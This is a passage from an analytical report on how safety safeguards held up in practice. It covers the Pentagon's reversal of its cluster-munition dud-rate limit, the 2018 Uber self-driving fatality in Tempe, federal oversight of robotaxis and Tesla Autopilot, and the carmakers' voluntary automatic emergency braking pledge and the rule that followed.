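The Pentagon also admitted that the safeguard was not ready. Shanahan cited "several years of budgets that under-invested in replacement systems", although his own department drafts the budget requests. Crosson said that the military had been unable to produce bombs with a failure rate of 1 per cent or less and did not know how long doing so would take, according to the news report *Pentagon puts off planned ban on use of cluster bombs*. His statement is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim about the CBU-105, unless he meant replacements for the rest of the arsenal.

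Some of these reasons are stronger than critics allowed. If war had broken out in Korea in 2019, commanders would have faced massed artillery without a weapon they had planned to use. Ryan Boone, an analyst quoted in the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, called this a "self-imposed capability gap" and saw the change as a stop-gap that gave the services time to field better weapons. But a stop-gap needs an end date, and Shanahan set none. The main terms changed as follows:

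| | Gates policy, 2008 | Shanahan policy, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Using weapons above 1 per cent | Forbidden after 2018, with no waiver | Allowed if a combatant commander approves |
| Old stocks | Out of use by the end of 2018 | Kept until there are "sufficient quantities" of better weapons |
| New purchases | Must be usable under the 1 per cent rule | Must meet 1 per cent or have "advanced features" that reduce the risk from duds |
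| Deadline | End of 2018 | "As rapidly as industry can support" |

The reversal also made the one per cent limit optional, since a new weapon could qualify on its features instead. The Congressional Research Service asked whether the Pentagon and its suppliers would still treat replacements as a priority without a deadline. Senior officials told Human Rights Watch that the old deadline had been "an aspirational goal", although the Pentagon's 2008 announcement had described it as the date by which the military would stop using the weapons altogether. The United States submitted its working paper on autonomous weapons, which included a section on self-destruct devices, only four months after the reversal.

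### Why the no-waiver rule did not hold

The rule against waivers stopped commanders from making exceptions to the policy, but the department's leaders could still replace the policy simply by issuing a memo. The Gates policy was therefore an aspiration, like Directive 3000.09, even though it looked more like a commitment than most laws.

In April 2017 Senators Dianne Feinstein and Patrick Leahy introduced a bill to write the 1 per cent limit into law, which would have made it harder to undo. The bill had not become law when Shanahan signed his memo seven months later.

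By comparison, every treaty member that had declared stocks, 42 countries in all, had destroyed them by 2026, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). Members can still leave, and Lithuania did so in March 2025, citing the threat from Russia. But it had to withdraw openly, and at least 47 countries condemned the decision. The treaty's record is partly due to self-selection, since the countries that joined were the ones most willing to give up the weapons. It does not show that the United States would have complied if it had joined.

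### What one per cent means, and who can check it

Even if the deadline had stayed in force, it would have been hard to tell whether a weapon met the standard. Some manufacturers claim dud rates of 2 to 5 per cent, while clearance specialists have often reported 10 to 30 per cent. The table shows how many duds different rates would leave from 10,000 submunitions, and from the 1.8 million or more that American and British forces used in the first three weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

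| Dud rate | Basis | Duds from 10,000 | Duds from 1.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Gates policy | 100 | 18,000 |
| 5% | Highest common manufacturers' claim | 500 | 90,000 |
| 10% | Low end of clearance reports | 1,000 | 180,000 |
| 30% | High end of clearance reports | 3,000 | 540,000 |

Much of the difference comes from the conditions. Many older submunitions have a simple mechanical fuze that needs a sharp impact. They may fail if they land in mud, catch in a tree, hit the ground at the wrong angle or have spent decades in storage. A test on a hard, flat range with new ammunition avoids most of these problems.

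A tester can easily drop enough submunitions to show that the dud rate is below 1 per cent, but the result holds only for the conditions of the test. If the tester drops 299 and all of them explode, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent, because a weapon with a 1 per cent dud rate would pass that test only about one time in twenty (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). Suppose, however, that a weapon fails 0.5 per cent of the time on hard ground and 10 per cent of the time in mud, and that a fifth of the submunitions land in mud and the rest on hard ground. The overall dud rate is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.4 per cent, so the weapon misses the standard even though it meets it on hard ground.

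Congress tried to deal with this in its export limits. The appropriations act for 2010 and its successors require that no more than 1 per cent of exported submunitions be left unexploded "across the range of intended operational environments", wording the Gates policy also used. This is better than a bare percentage because it rules out relying on hard ground alone. But it doesn't specify which environments count or how much weight each should get, so an armed service that verifies its own weapons can choose a favourable mix. The limit also applies only to submunitions "after arming", so one that never armed may not count as a failure, even though a farmer who finds it cannot tell whether it armed.

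The manufacturer of the Israeli M85, a submunition with a self-destruct device, advertised a "hazardous dud" rate below 0.1 per cent. Researchers with Norwegian People's Aid examined sites in Lebanon after the 2006 war and found that about 10 per cent had failed to explode, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026). The two figures may not count quite the same thing, since "hazardous" could leave out some duds, but a hundredfold gap is still a reason to doubt the manufacturer's claim. Human Rights Watch cites dud rates of 14 to 23 per cent for older American submunitions even in tests.

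Field estimates are also uncertain, because clearance teams can count the duds they find but often have to estimate how many submunitions fell. For Lebanon in 2006, the United Nations put the dud rate of older American-made weapons at roughly 40 per cent, while one press report put the failure rate of Israel's cluster weapons at more than 70 per cent. The Pentagon had planned to check dud rates after use, but its only reported use of cluster munitions since 2003 was a single strike in Yemen in 2009, too little to settle the question.

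### Transfers to Ukraine

The Gates policy would have barred the Pentagon from transferring cluster munitions above the one per cent limit after 2018. In July 2023 the United States announced that it would send cluster munitions to Ukraine, where Russia was already using its own. More than two-thirds of NATO members had banned such weapons (Miller, Copp and Baldor, *White House defends giving cluster bombs to Ukraine*, 2023). The administration argued that they would be especially useful against dug-in Russian positions. By October 2024 it had announced at least seven transfers (Human Rights Watch, *Cluster Munitions States Should Uphold Ban Treaty*, 2025).

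The export limit was still law, and Responsible Statecraft's *New US cluster bombs pose 'severe, foreseeable dangers'* reported that the transfers appeared to violate it. Basmaci and Chappell's *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy* explains that the president can override the restriction in exceptional circumstances, and that President Biden waived it at least seven times. The statute did not keep the weapons out of Ukraine, but it forced the president to make repeated exceptions, whereas Shanahan had lifted the limit on the Pentagon's own use indefinitely with one signature.

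In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a plan for Türkiye to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions. They had been in Turkish stockpiles for decades, according to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026), and fuzes tend to become less reliable with age.

### The XM1208

The Pentagon now says it has a weapon that complies with its policy. On 30 September 2025 it awarded a no-bid contract for a 155 mm artillery shell, the XM1208, to Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company. The contract allows orders of up to $829.1 million, and the initial deal was worth $210 million. Another Israeli company, IMI Systems, had developed the shell as the M999 after international criticism of Israel's cluster bombing in 2006, and the US military began testing it in 2017. Elbit bought IMI in 2018 and cancelled production after investors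 objected.

Each XM1208 shell releases nine bomblets, which should explode in the air and scatter 1,200 tungsten fragments apiece. The claimed dud rate is below 1 per cent, thanks to several backup fuzes. There is good reason to expect fewer duds, because each shell carries far fewer bomblets than older designs and a bomblet that explodes in the air depends less on hard soil. At 1 per cent, the XM1208 would leave about one dud for every eleven shells, whereas a single older shell with 50 submunitions and a 14 per cent dud rate would leave seven.

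The public evidence for the 1 per cent figure is thin. Contractors cite results from test conditions. When The Intercept asked about the failure rate, an Army spokesman said the shell had passed all required tests and complied with the Pentagon's cluster munition policy. But that policy, issued in 2017, also accepts weapons with "advanced features", so compliance does not by itself establish a rate below 1 per cent. Photographs in The Guardian suggest that Israel fired M999 shells in Lebanon, but nobody has published a dud rate for their use there.

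The dud rate will matter more if production grows. In December 2025 the Army looked for American companies able to make 30,000 of the shells a year, which would contain 270,000 bomblets. If the Army fired them all, 2,700 bomblets would fail to explode at a 1 per cent dud rate, and 27,000 at the 10 per cent rate found for the M85 in Lebanon.

Israel has resumed production of cluster munitions under the American contract, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026), which summarises the Cluster Munition Monitor 2026. Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty, and Russia was the only other country to vote against it.

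The Monitor's researchers recorded at least 1,063 people killed or injured by cluster munitions in 2025, including 927 in Ukraine. This was one of the highest annual totals they have found. Attacks caused 946 of the casualties and leftover submunitions caused 117, so even a dud rate of zero would not have prevented most of them. But duds caused about three-quarters of the more than 24,800 casualties the Monitor has documented since the 1960s, and the duds left in Ukraine will remain dangerous until someone clears them.

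## Self-driving cars: backup drivers, an oversight committee and driver monitoring

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads have usually promised that a person at the wheel will take over if the software fails. This safeguard requires no new technology, but drivers with almost nothing to do for hours may not notice the few seconds in which they need to take over. Arizona relied on this promise when it let Uber test its cars there. On 18 March 2018, one of the cars hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The backup driver had been looking down at her phone.

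### Arizona opens its roads

Governor Doug Ducey invited the industry to Arizona with an executive order on 25 August 2015. The order let companies test automated cars with or without anyone inside, and they did not have to apply. For the automated driving itself, it required only that a person, in the car or elsewhere, direct it if necessary. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes these terms. It is a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules.

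The order also created a Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee of nine state officials. It first met almost a year later, for 42 minutes, to see a presentation and hear public comments, according to ABC15's *Governor's Office* (2018). It met again in October 2016, but nobody took minutes, and it did not formally meet again before the crash. 12 News counted only the first meeting. The state transport department, which had two seats, said members had kept talking informally.

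Ducey's office said the committee had "fulfilled its purpose", which was to advise on how to advance testing. It had reviewed the governor's order at one meeting and federal guidelines at the other. That is a fair defence of the members, since a committee with that purpose had no duty to inspect cars, but it undermines the state's use of the committee as a reassurance. In December 2016 the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) advertised that the state required "no special permits or licensing". It then said the committee would help companies while "also promoting public safety".

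Uber had just left California, where it had started testing without a permit. It argued that its cars did not meet the state's definition of autonomous vehicles because safety drivers were always present (Fortune, 2016). California revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber took them to Arizona, where it had already begun testing in August. That month, an executive emailed Ducey's deputy chief of staff to say that there would be "safety drivers at the wheel", so the cars would look much like others on the road. The executive also asked for a "discreet" contact in the Phoenix police. After the crash, The Guardian used the emails to argue that the state had helped Uber test in secret, which Ducey's office called "categorically false", according to CBS News' *Arizona's relationship with Uber under scrutiny*.

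Uber therefore cited its backup drivers in California to argue that it needed no permit, and in Arizona to reassure officials. The best evidence that Arizona relied on backup drivers is a second executive order, which Ducey signed 17 days before the crash. The order required companies testing empty cars to state in writing that the cars met federal standards, or had an exemption, and could stop safely if the system failed. Companies with a person in the car had to submit nothing. Still, Ducey had opened the roads a year before Uber's email and was eager to attract the industry, so he would probably have admitted Uber anyway.

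### Warnings before the crash

Arizona did not require companies to report their cars' performance. The New York Times later obtained some of the figures, which 12 News summarised. Uber's cars in Arizona were failing to reach the company's target of 13 miles between driver interventions, while cars from its competitor Waymo averaged 5,600 miles. The comparison is crude because the two companies' routes may have differed, and the NTSB noted criticism that a company can reduce interventions by letting the software continue into riskier situations. But these problems are unlikely to explain a more than 400-fold difference.

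Five days before the crash, an Uber employee named Miller warned executives that a car was damaged "nearly every other day in February", Fortune (2018) reported. Miller added that several backup drivers did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained. Uber's own records, which the safety board examined, list only 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's. Miller's figure may have included minor damage or cars under manual control. Arizona had no procedure for bringing either set of figures to an official's attention.

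### 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. Just before 10 p.m. it was travelling at about 44 mph on a lit road in Tempe, on a route that Uber's fleet had driven some 50,000 times. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. She had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which the board thought might have impaired her judgement.

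The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The board reconstructed what the software did next:

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
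| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a "goal" that depended on its class. A bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of travelling along the lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the previous positions. It kept reclassifying Herzberg as she walked steadily across the road, and each time it treated her as a new object with no history of movement.

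The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that one would cross only if it kept recognising the person as a pedestrian, and it never recognised Herzberg as one. Uber knew that people crossed in such places, because it trained its backup drivers to expect them, but it left the hazard to those drivers.

Uber also limited the emergency braking of the car, which hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), the software waited one second without braking or giving a warning. Uber added this delay to rule out false alarms, which could make a car brake violently for no reason. After that second, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision entirely. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, although hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

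The Volvo had left the factory with automatic emergency braking, which carmakers had voluntarily pledged to make standard. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result in tests with a real car and a dummy. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority, and both systems ran together.

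### The person at the wheel

Uber told its backup drivers to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. The driver in Tempe spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The board estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

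Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people. The second sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, gave that task to the driver and removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars. The second employee's main job had not been to watch the road, so it is uncertain whether a second person would have seen Herzberg, but the driver would have found it much harder to watch television beside a colleague.

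A camera was recording the driver, but supervisors seldom watched the footage, usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. Uber's policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while driving, but it dismissed only nine of the 18 and retrained the rest. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's footage before the crash.

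| Assumed safeguard | What was running that night |
|---|---|
| Backup driver watching the road | A trained driver, distracted by her phone |
| Second employee in the car | Nobody, since autumn 2017 |
| Software that anticipates pedestrians | Detected Herzberg but never classified her as a pedestrian |
| Uber's emergency braking | Held back for a second, then limited to a gradual slowdown |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Switched off |
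| Camera on the driver | Recording, with nobody watching |
| Ban on phones | In force, but loosely enforced |
| State oversight committee | No formal meeting since October 2016 |

Most of these safeguards existed, and some had worked well elsewhere. Uber's promise to Ducey's office was true, since a safety driver was at the wheel, as the governor's office pointed out after the crash. But Uber had promised only that someone would be in the seat, without specifying how attentive that person would be or how anyone would check. After the crash Uber brought back the second employee and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

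### What the safety board asked for

The board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety management, Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's "insufficient oversight" as contributing factors. Ducey had suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. But when the board reported in November 2019, Arizona had not changed its rules, and any other company could still test there as Uber had.

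The board recommended that Arizona make companies apply before testing and explain how they would deal with inattentive drivers. A group of experts would judge each application before the state issued a permit, and could reject applications, a power the oversight committee never had.

Pennsylvania's guidance, which the crash had influenced, offered a partial model. It called for a second person in the car or extra driver training for tests above 25 mph. Applying was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and officials asked each for more information before approving its application. California required permits by law. The board admitted that nobody had thoroughly studied whether such rules made testing safer.

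The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards for vehicles, while the states regulate drivers. NHTSA had no standards for automated driving and had instead, since 2017, invited companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments. These covered 12 topics, including how a car detects objects and what it does when its software fails. NHTSA did not approve or grade them. By late 2019, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California. Uber published its assessment in November 2018, almost eight months after the crash.

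NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to make the self-assessments mandatory for companies testing on public roads, and to judge whether each company's safeguards were adequate, including its monitoring of backup drivers. NHTSA (2020) declined on 6 March, saying it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate the information and that the voluntary approach was the "best and quickest way" to achieve transparency and safety. It said it would reconsider once there was "greater understanding and consensus".

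NHTSA had a reasonable argument against grading the reports. A federal approval based on poor measures could give the public false confidence, and the board acknowledged how hard it was to measure a car's ability to perceive its surroundings. But this does not explain why NHTSA would not at least require companies to submit a report. NHTSA also could have asked whether anyone was watching the camera pointed at the driver without having to measure the car's perception. Its offer to reconsider had no date and depended on agreement among the companies it would regulate.

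### Tesla and the inattentive owner

The same problem affects cars that the public can buy. Tesla's Autopilot steers and keeps a safe distance from other vehicles, but relies on the driver to watch the road. In May 2016 a Tesla driver died in Williston, Florida, when his car hit a lorry crossing the highway. Autopilot checked that drivers were attentive by sensing force on the steering wheel. On that trip, it detected his hands for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes he used it.

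In 2017 the safety board recommended that six carmakers find ways to "more effectively sense the driver's level of engagement" and warn drivers who were not paying attention. BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Volkswagen and Volvo replied formally, but Tesla did not. In February 2020 Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, complained that the board had heard nothing from Tesla in 881 days.

Tesla shortened the time that drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before getting a warning, and in 2021 it began using a camera inside some cars to detect inattention. That October, Sumwalt's successor, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that the company had still not formally responded, and urged it to act on the recommendations.

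NHTSA has the legal powers that the board lacks. In December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla sent the cars a software update with more prominent warnings, though it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. In April 2024 NHTSA reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to have played a part. It also opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, since updated cars were still crashing, and noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part.

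Tesla says that Autopilot does not make a car autonomous, that the company tells drivers to stay attentive with their hands on the wheel, and that the driver is always responsible. This position has some merit, since Tesla has told drivers what the system requires, and in Tempe too the board put the driver's inattention first among the causes. But making drivers responsible does little to keep their eyes on the road, because it only determines whom to blame after a crash.

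Research on automation, which the board reviewed in its Tempe report, has found that people are poor at watching an automated system for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. A backup driver has less reason to stay alert in a car that has driven perfectly for a month than in one that needs help every few miles, so this safeguard tends to weaken as the software improves.

### Cars with nobody at the wheel

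One answer is to make the software good enough to do without a driver. Waymo has carried passengers without one for several years. Its researchers compared 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without a driver, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, according to a headline in Carrier Management (2026).

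Waymo's study covered too few miles to usefully compare deaths, since the United States has only a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. The results also apply only to Waymo, in the places where it operates. But they are strong evidence that a driverless service can be safer than human drivers, and a rule requiring every such service to keep a backup driver might now do little good.

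Driverless cars have also caused problems that injury statistics can miss. They have driven around stopped school buses and into construction zones, and have frozen at busy junctions and on flooded roads. In July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told developers to fix "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. The government called a car that cannot deal safely with them "a danger to the general public", according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, then recalled its entire fleet of 105 vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke.

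### US policy in 2026

Later that month NHTSA allowed Zoox to put up to 2,500 vehicles a year into commercial service for two years. The total of 5,000 is almost 50 times its existing fleet. Zoox needed an exemption because its vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals. Waymo's current fleet does not need one, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. The United States still has no federal standard for how well driving software must drive, so whether a company needs an exemption depends on the vehicle's equipment. States can set their own requirements, and Zoox needs state and local approval before it can charge passengers.

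NHTSA (2026) exempted Zoox from parts of eight standards, including those for windscreen wipers, mirrors and brakes, after finding its vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. Morrison told Reuters that Zoox's equipment exceeded what the waived rules would have achieved, but the agency still wanted "to make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately". NHTSA will do much of that checking while the vehicles carry paying passengers.

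The exemption has strict conditions, which Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* sets out. Zoox must:

- have trained remote assistants available at all times
- keep its vehicles off the road in bad weather
- report crashes within set periods
- send NHTSA monthly reports on events such as lane departures and traffic citations
- be able to stop the whole fleet if NHTSA identifies an imminent danger.

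Zoox's permission is conditional. NHTSA receives regular data and can change, suspend or revoke the permission, and Zoox cannot cancel that decision. This makes the arrangement far stronger than Arizona's. The permission also expires on 31 July 2028 unless NHTSA acts. The main thing missing is an acceptance test, because the published conditions give no crash rate or other figure at which Zoox would lose its permission. NHTSA also intends the conditions to "evolve as Zoox's technology advances". Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) objects that building oversight around one company could let that company shape the rules for its competitors.

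Safety self-assessments remain voluntary. NHTSA said in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* that it was updating its technical guidance for the first time since 2017, but it did not announce plans to make the assessments mandatory. A draft House bill would require makers of automated commercial vehicles to document that the vehicles are at least as safe as those with human drivers. Baker Donelson said efforts in Congress appeared to have stalled.

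NHTSA has promised a federal performance standard, which Morrison expects by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029. The agency plans to identify the driving skills that software must have and to develop objective, repeatable tests for them. This would supply the consensus that NHTSA said was missing in 2020. But the work is at an early stage, and the agency still intends to ask the public how it should measure safety. It is also spending $5 million over three years on a group of experts who will gather data for the standard. If the group takes the full three years, it will finish in mid-2029, after Morrison's target and about a year after Zoox's exemption expires. Once the standard is in place, companies would certify their own compliance, as carmakers already do with other federal standards.

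Meanwhile NHTSA is removing rules written for human drivers. In June it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, and it plans similar changes to the rules on mirrors and controls. Many of these changes are sensible, since a brake pedal is of little use in a car with no driver. But NHTSA says companies may no longer need exemptions once the changes are complete. The strictest conditions on Zoox come from its exemption. If NHTSA removes the old rules before the performance standard is in place, a company could launch a similar vehicle without accepting those conditions. NHTSA could still investigate crashes and order recalls, but only after the vehicles were on the road.

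## Automatic emergency braking: a voluntary pledge that was kept

Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which Uber had switched off in the car that killed Elaine Herzberg, uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect an imminent crash. It warns the driver, then applies the brakes if the driver does too little. In March 2016, 20 carmakers pledged to make it standard on nearly all the cars and light trucks they sold in the United States. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, cited the pledge when it refused to write a binding rule. All 20 kept the pledge, though no law required them to.

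### What the companies promised

In September 2015, NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) challenged the industry to make AEB standard, and ten companies agreed at the start. By 17 March 2016 the group had grown to 20, with more than 99 per cent of the US market. The companies pledged that vehicles with a maximum loaded weight of 8,500 pounds or less would have AEB by 1 September 2022, and those of up to 10,000 pounds by 1 September 2025 (IIHS, 2016). The pledge applied to "virtually all" vehicles, which in practice meant 95 per cent of each company's production.

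To count toward the pledge, a vehicle needed a collision warning that met some of NHTSA's timing requirements and automatic braking that passed an IIHS test. In the test, the car was driven towards another vehicle at 12 mph and again at 25 mph, and it had to slow by at least 10 mph in one run or 5 mph in both. A car could therefore pass even if it hit the other vehicle at 20 mph in the faster run.

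The companies also agreed to file yearly progress reports on a public government website, and NHTSA and IIHS agreed to publish updates. The pledge had a specification, a date and a test, but no penalty, so it was an aspiration by the strict standard. Outsiders could still check whether companies kept it far more easily than they could check the Pentagon's dud rate.

### The petition for a binding rule

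In January 2016, while the companies were still negotiating, Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, petitioned the agency to require AEB. They argued that nobody could enforce a voluntary pledge. They later added that the pledge used weaker tests than NHTSA's own safety ratings and left out a feature that adds force when a driver brakes too gently. In May, the Center for Auto Safety (2016) and its allies sent a letter pressing for an answer. They eventually complained to a court that NHTSA was ignoring their petition, as Law360's *NHTSA Ignoring Automatic Braking Rule Petition, Court Told* reported.

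NHTSA denied the petition on 18 January 2017, two days before a new president took office. In its Federal Register notice (2017), the agency argued that the pledge and the safety ratings together would bring benefits "substantially similar" to those of a rule, up to three years sooner. IIHS estimated that getting those benefits sooner would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries. NHTSA saw no evidence of a market failure and wanted to spend its time on other rules, including one on automatic braking for heavy trucks. It promised to monitor the companies and said it could still start work on a rule later.

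The notice is strong evidence that NHTSA relied on the pledge, since the agency named it among its reasons for the denial. It is less certain that the pledge caused the denial, because NHTSA had other priorities and might have refused anyway. The agency was also judging the adequacy of an agreement it had helped to negotiate.

The denial also relied on NHTSA's safety ratings, which improved much more slowly than the agency had suggested. In December 2015 NHTSA proposed letting AEB raise a vehicle's overall score and adding pedestrian braking to the ratings, starting in model year 2018. It did not make a final decision to add pedestrian braking until December 2024, and NHTSA (2025) then postponed that change from model year 2026 to 2027. The companies, by contrast, met their deadline for lighter vehicles.

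### What the companies delivered

The table shows what share of vehicles up to 8,500 pounds had AEB, for production years ending in August. NHTSA published the 2017 figures, and the later ones come from IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). The companies supplied the numbers themselves.

| Company | 2017 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
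| Mercedes-Benz | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Toyota | 56% | Over 95% | Over 95% |
| Honda | 30% | 93% | 100% |
| General Motors | 20% | 73% | 98% |
| Fiat Chrysler, later Stellantis | 6% | 96% | 96% |
| Ford | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| Porsche | 0% | 70% | 96% |

Four companies had reached 95 per cent by August 2019. Ten had done so a year later, though IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) noted that five others had equipped less than half of their vehicles. Automotive Fleet's *Ford and Honda Meet Autobrake Pledge to Boost Safety* (2021) put the total at 12. It rose to 15 in 2022, when Stellantis went from 43 per cent to more than 95 per cent in a year, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). The last five companies reached the target in the production year that began on the deadline, 1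 September 2022.

The reporting rules were lenient in places. Companies could at first leave out vehicles with manual gearboxes, and they could stop reporting once they had met the target. Honda passed 95 per cent in 2021 and then slipped to 93 per cent. The public could see the drop only because Honda kept reporting.

The target for heavier vehicles had a larger gap. IIHS announced on 2 December 2026, in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*, that the companies had met it. However, the 95 per cent threshold applied to all of a company's vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, so a company that sold mostly lighter vehicles could leave many big pickups and vans without AEB. General Motors was already above the threshold in 2023, although it had equipped only 6 per cent of its heavier vehicles. Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had equipped all of theirs by then. Stellantis, which stood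 at 47 per cent, reached 100 per cent in the production year that ended in August 2026.

### How well the brakes work

IIHS has found that a collision warning combined with AEB cuts rear-end crashes by about half, more than the 40 per cent it expected in 2016. The warning alone cuts them by nearly a third, so AEB seems to prevent about a quarter of the crashes that would still happen with only a warning.

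In 2023 IIHS, which helped to broker the pledge, projected that it would prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. That is modest compared with the nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles that police recorded in 2019 alone. New cars replace old ones slowly, and some companies would have fitted AEB without a pledge.

The pledge did little about the deadliest crashes because it did not require cars to detect pedestrians. Crashes killed 6,272 pedestrians in 2019, while rear-end crashes killed 1,798 people. Many companies added pedestrian detection anyway, partly because IIHS began rating it that year. IIHS estimates that pedestrian detection reduces pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 per cent. But 77 per cent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, where cameras work less well.

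### The federal standard of 2024

In November 2021, Congress ordered the government to require AEB on all new passenger vehicles. NHTSA issued the resulting rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, in May 2024. By then, the agency no longer believed that the pledge and the ratings would do about as much good as a rule. It found that the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur at speeds above 25 mph, which the pledge did not cover, and that only regulation could ensure that every vehicle met a minimum standard.

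| | 2016 pledge | 2024 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid contact at up to 62 mph |
| Top speed for automatic braking | Nothing required above 25 mph | 90 mph for vehicles, 45 mph for pedestrians |
| Pedestrians | Not covered | Detect them in daylight and darkness |
| Coverage | 95 per cent of each company's output | All new light vehicles |
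| Deadline | September 2022, or 2025 for heavier vehicles | September 2029, or 2030 for small manufacturers |
| Legal force | None | Binding |

The standard is much harder to meet. A moving car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so the brakes must absorb about ten times as much energy to stop a car from 62 mph as to slow it from 25 mph to 15 mph. The sensors must also recognise the danger from much further away. NHTSA's 2023 proposal applied the 62 mph limit to tests in which the driver also brakes, and a 50 mph limit to tests in which the driver does not. The agency estimated that the final rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen more than 24,000 injuries a year.

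In June 2024, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), NHTSA made small changes that November. The group's president called the outcome "disastrous" and said the rule would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. The group sued on 17 January 2025. In February, the court agreed to put the case on hold while the new administration reviewed the rule, and it was still on hold in April 2026.

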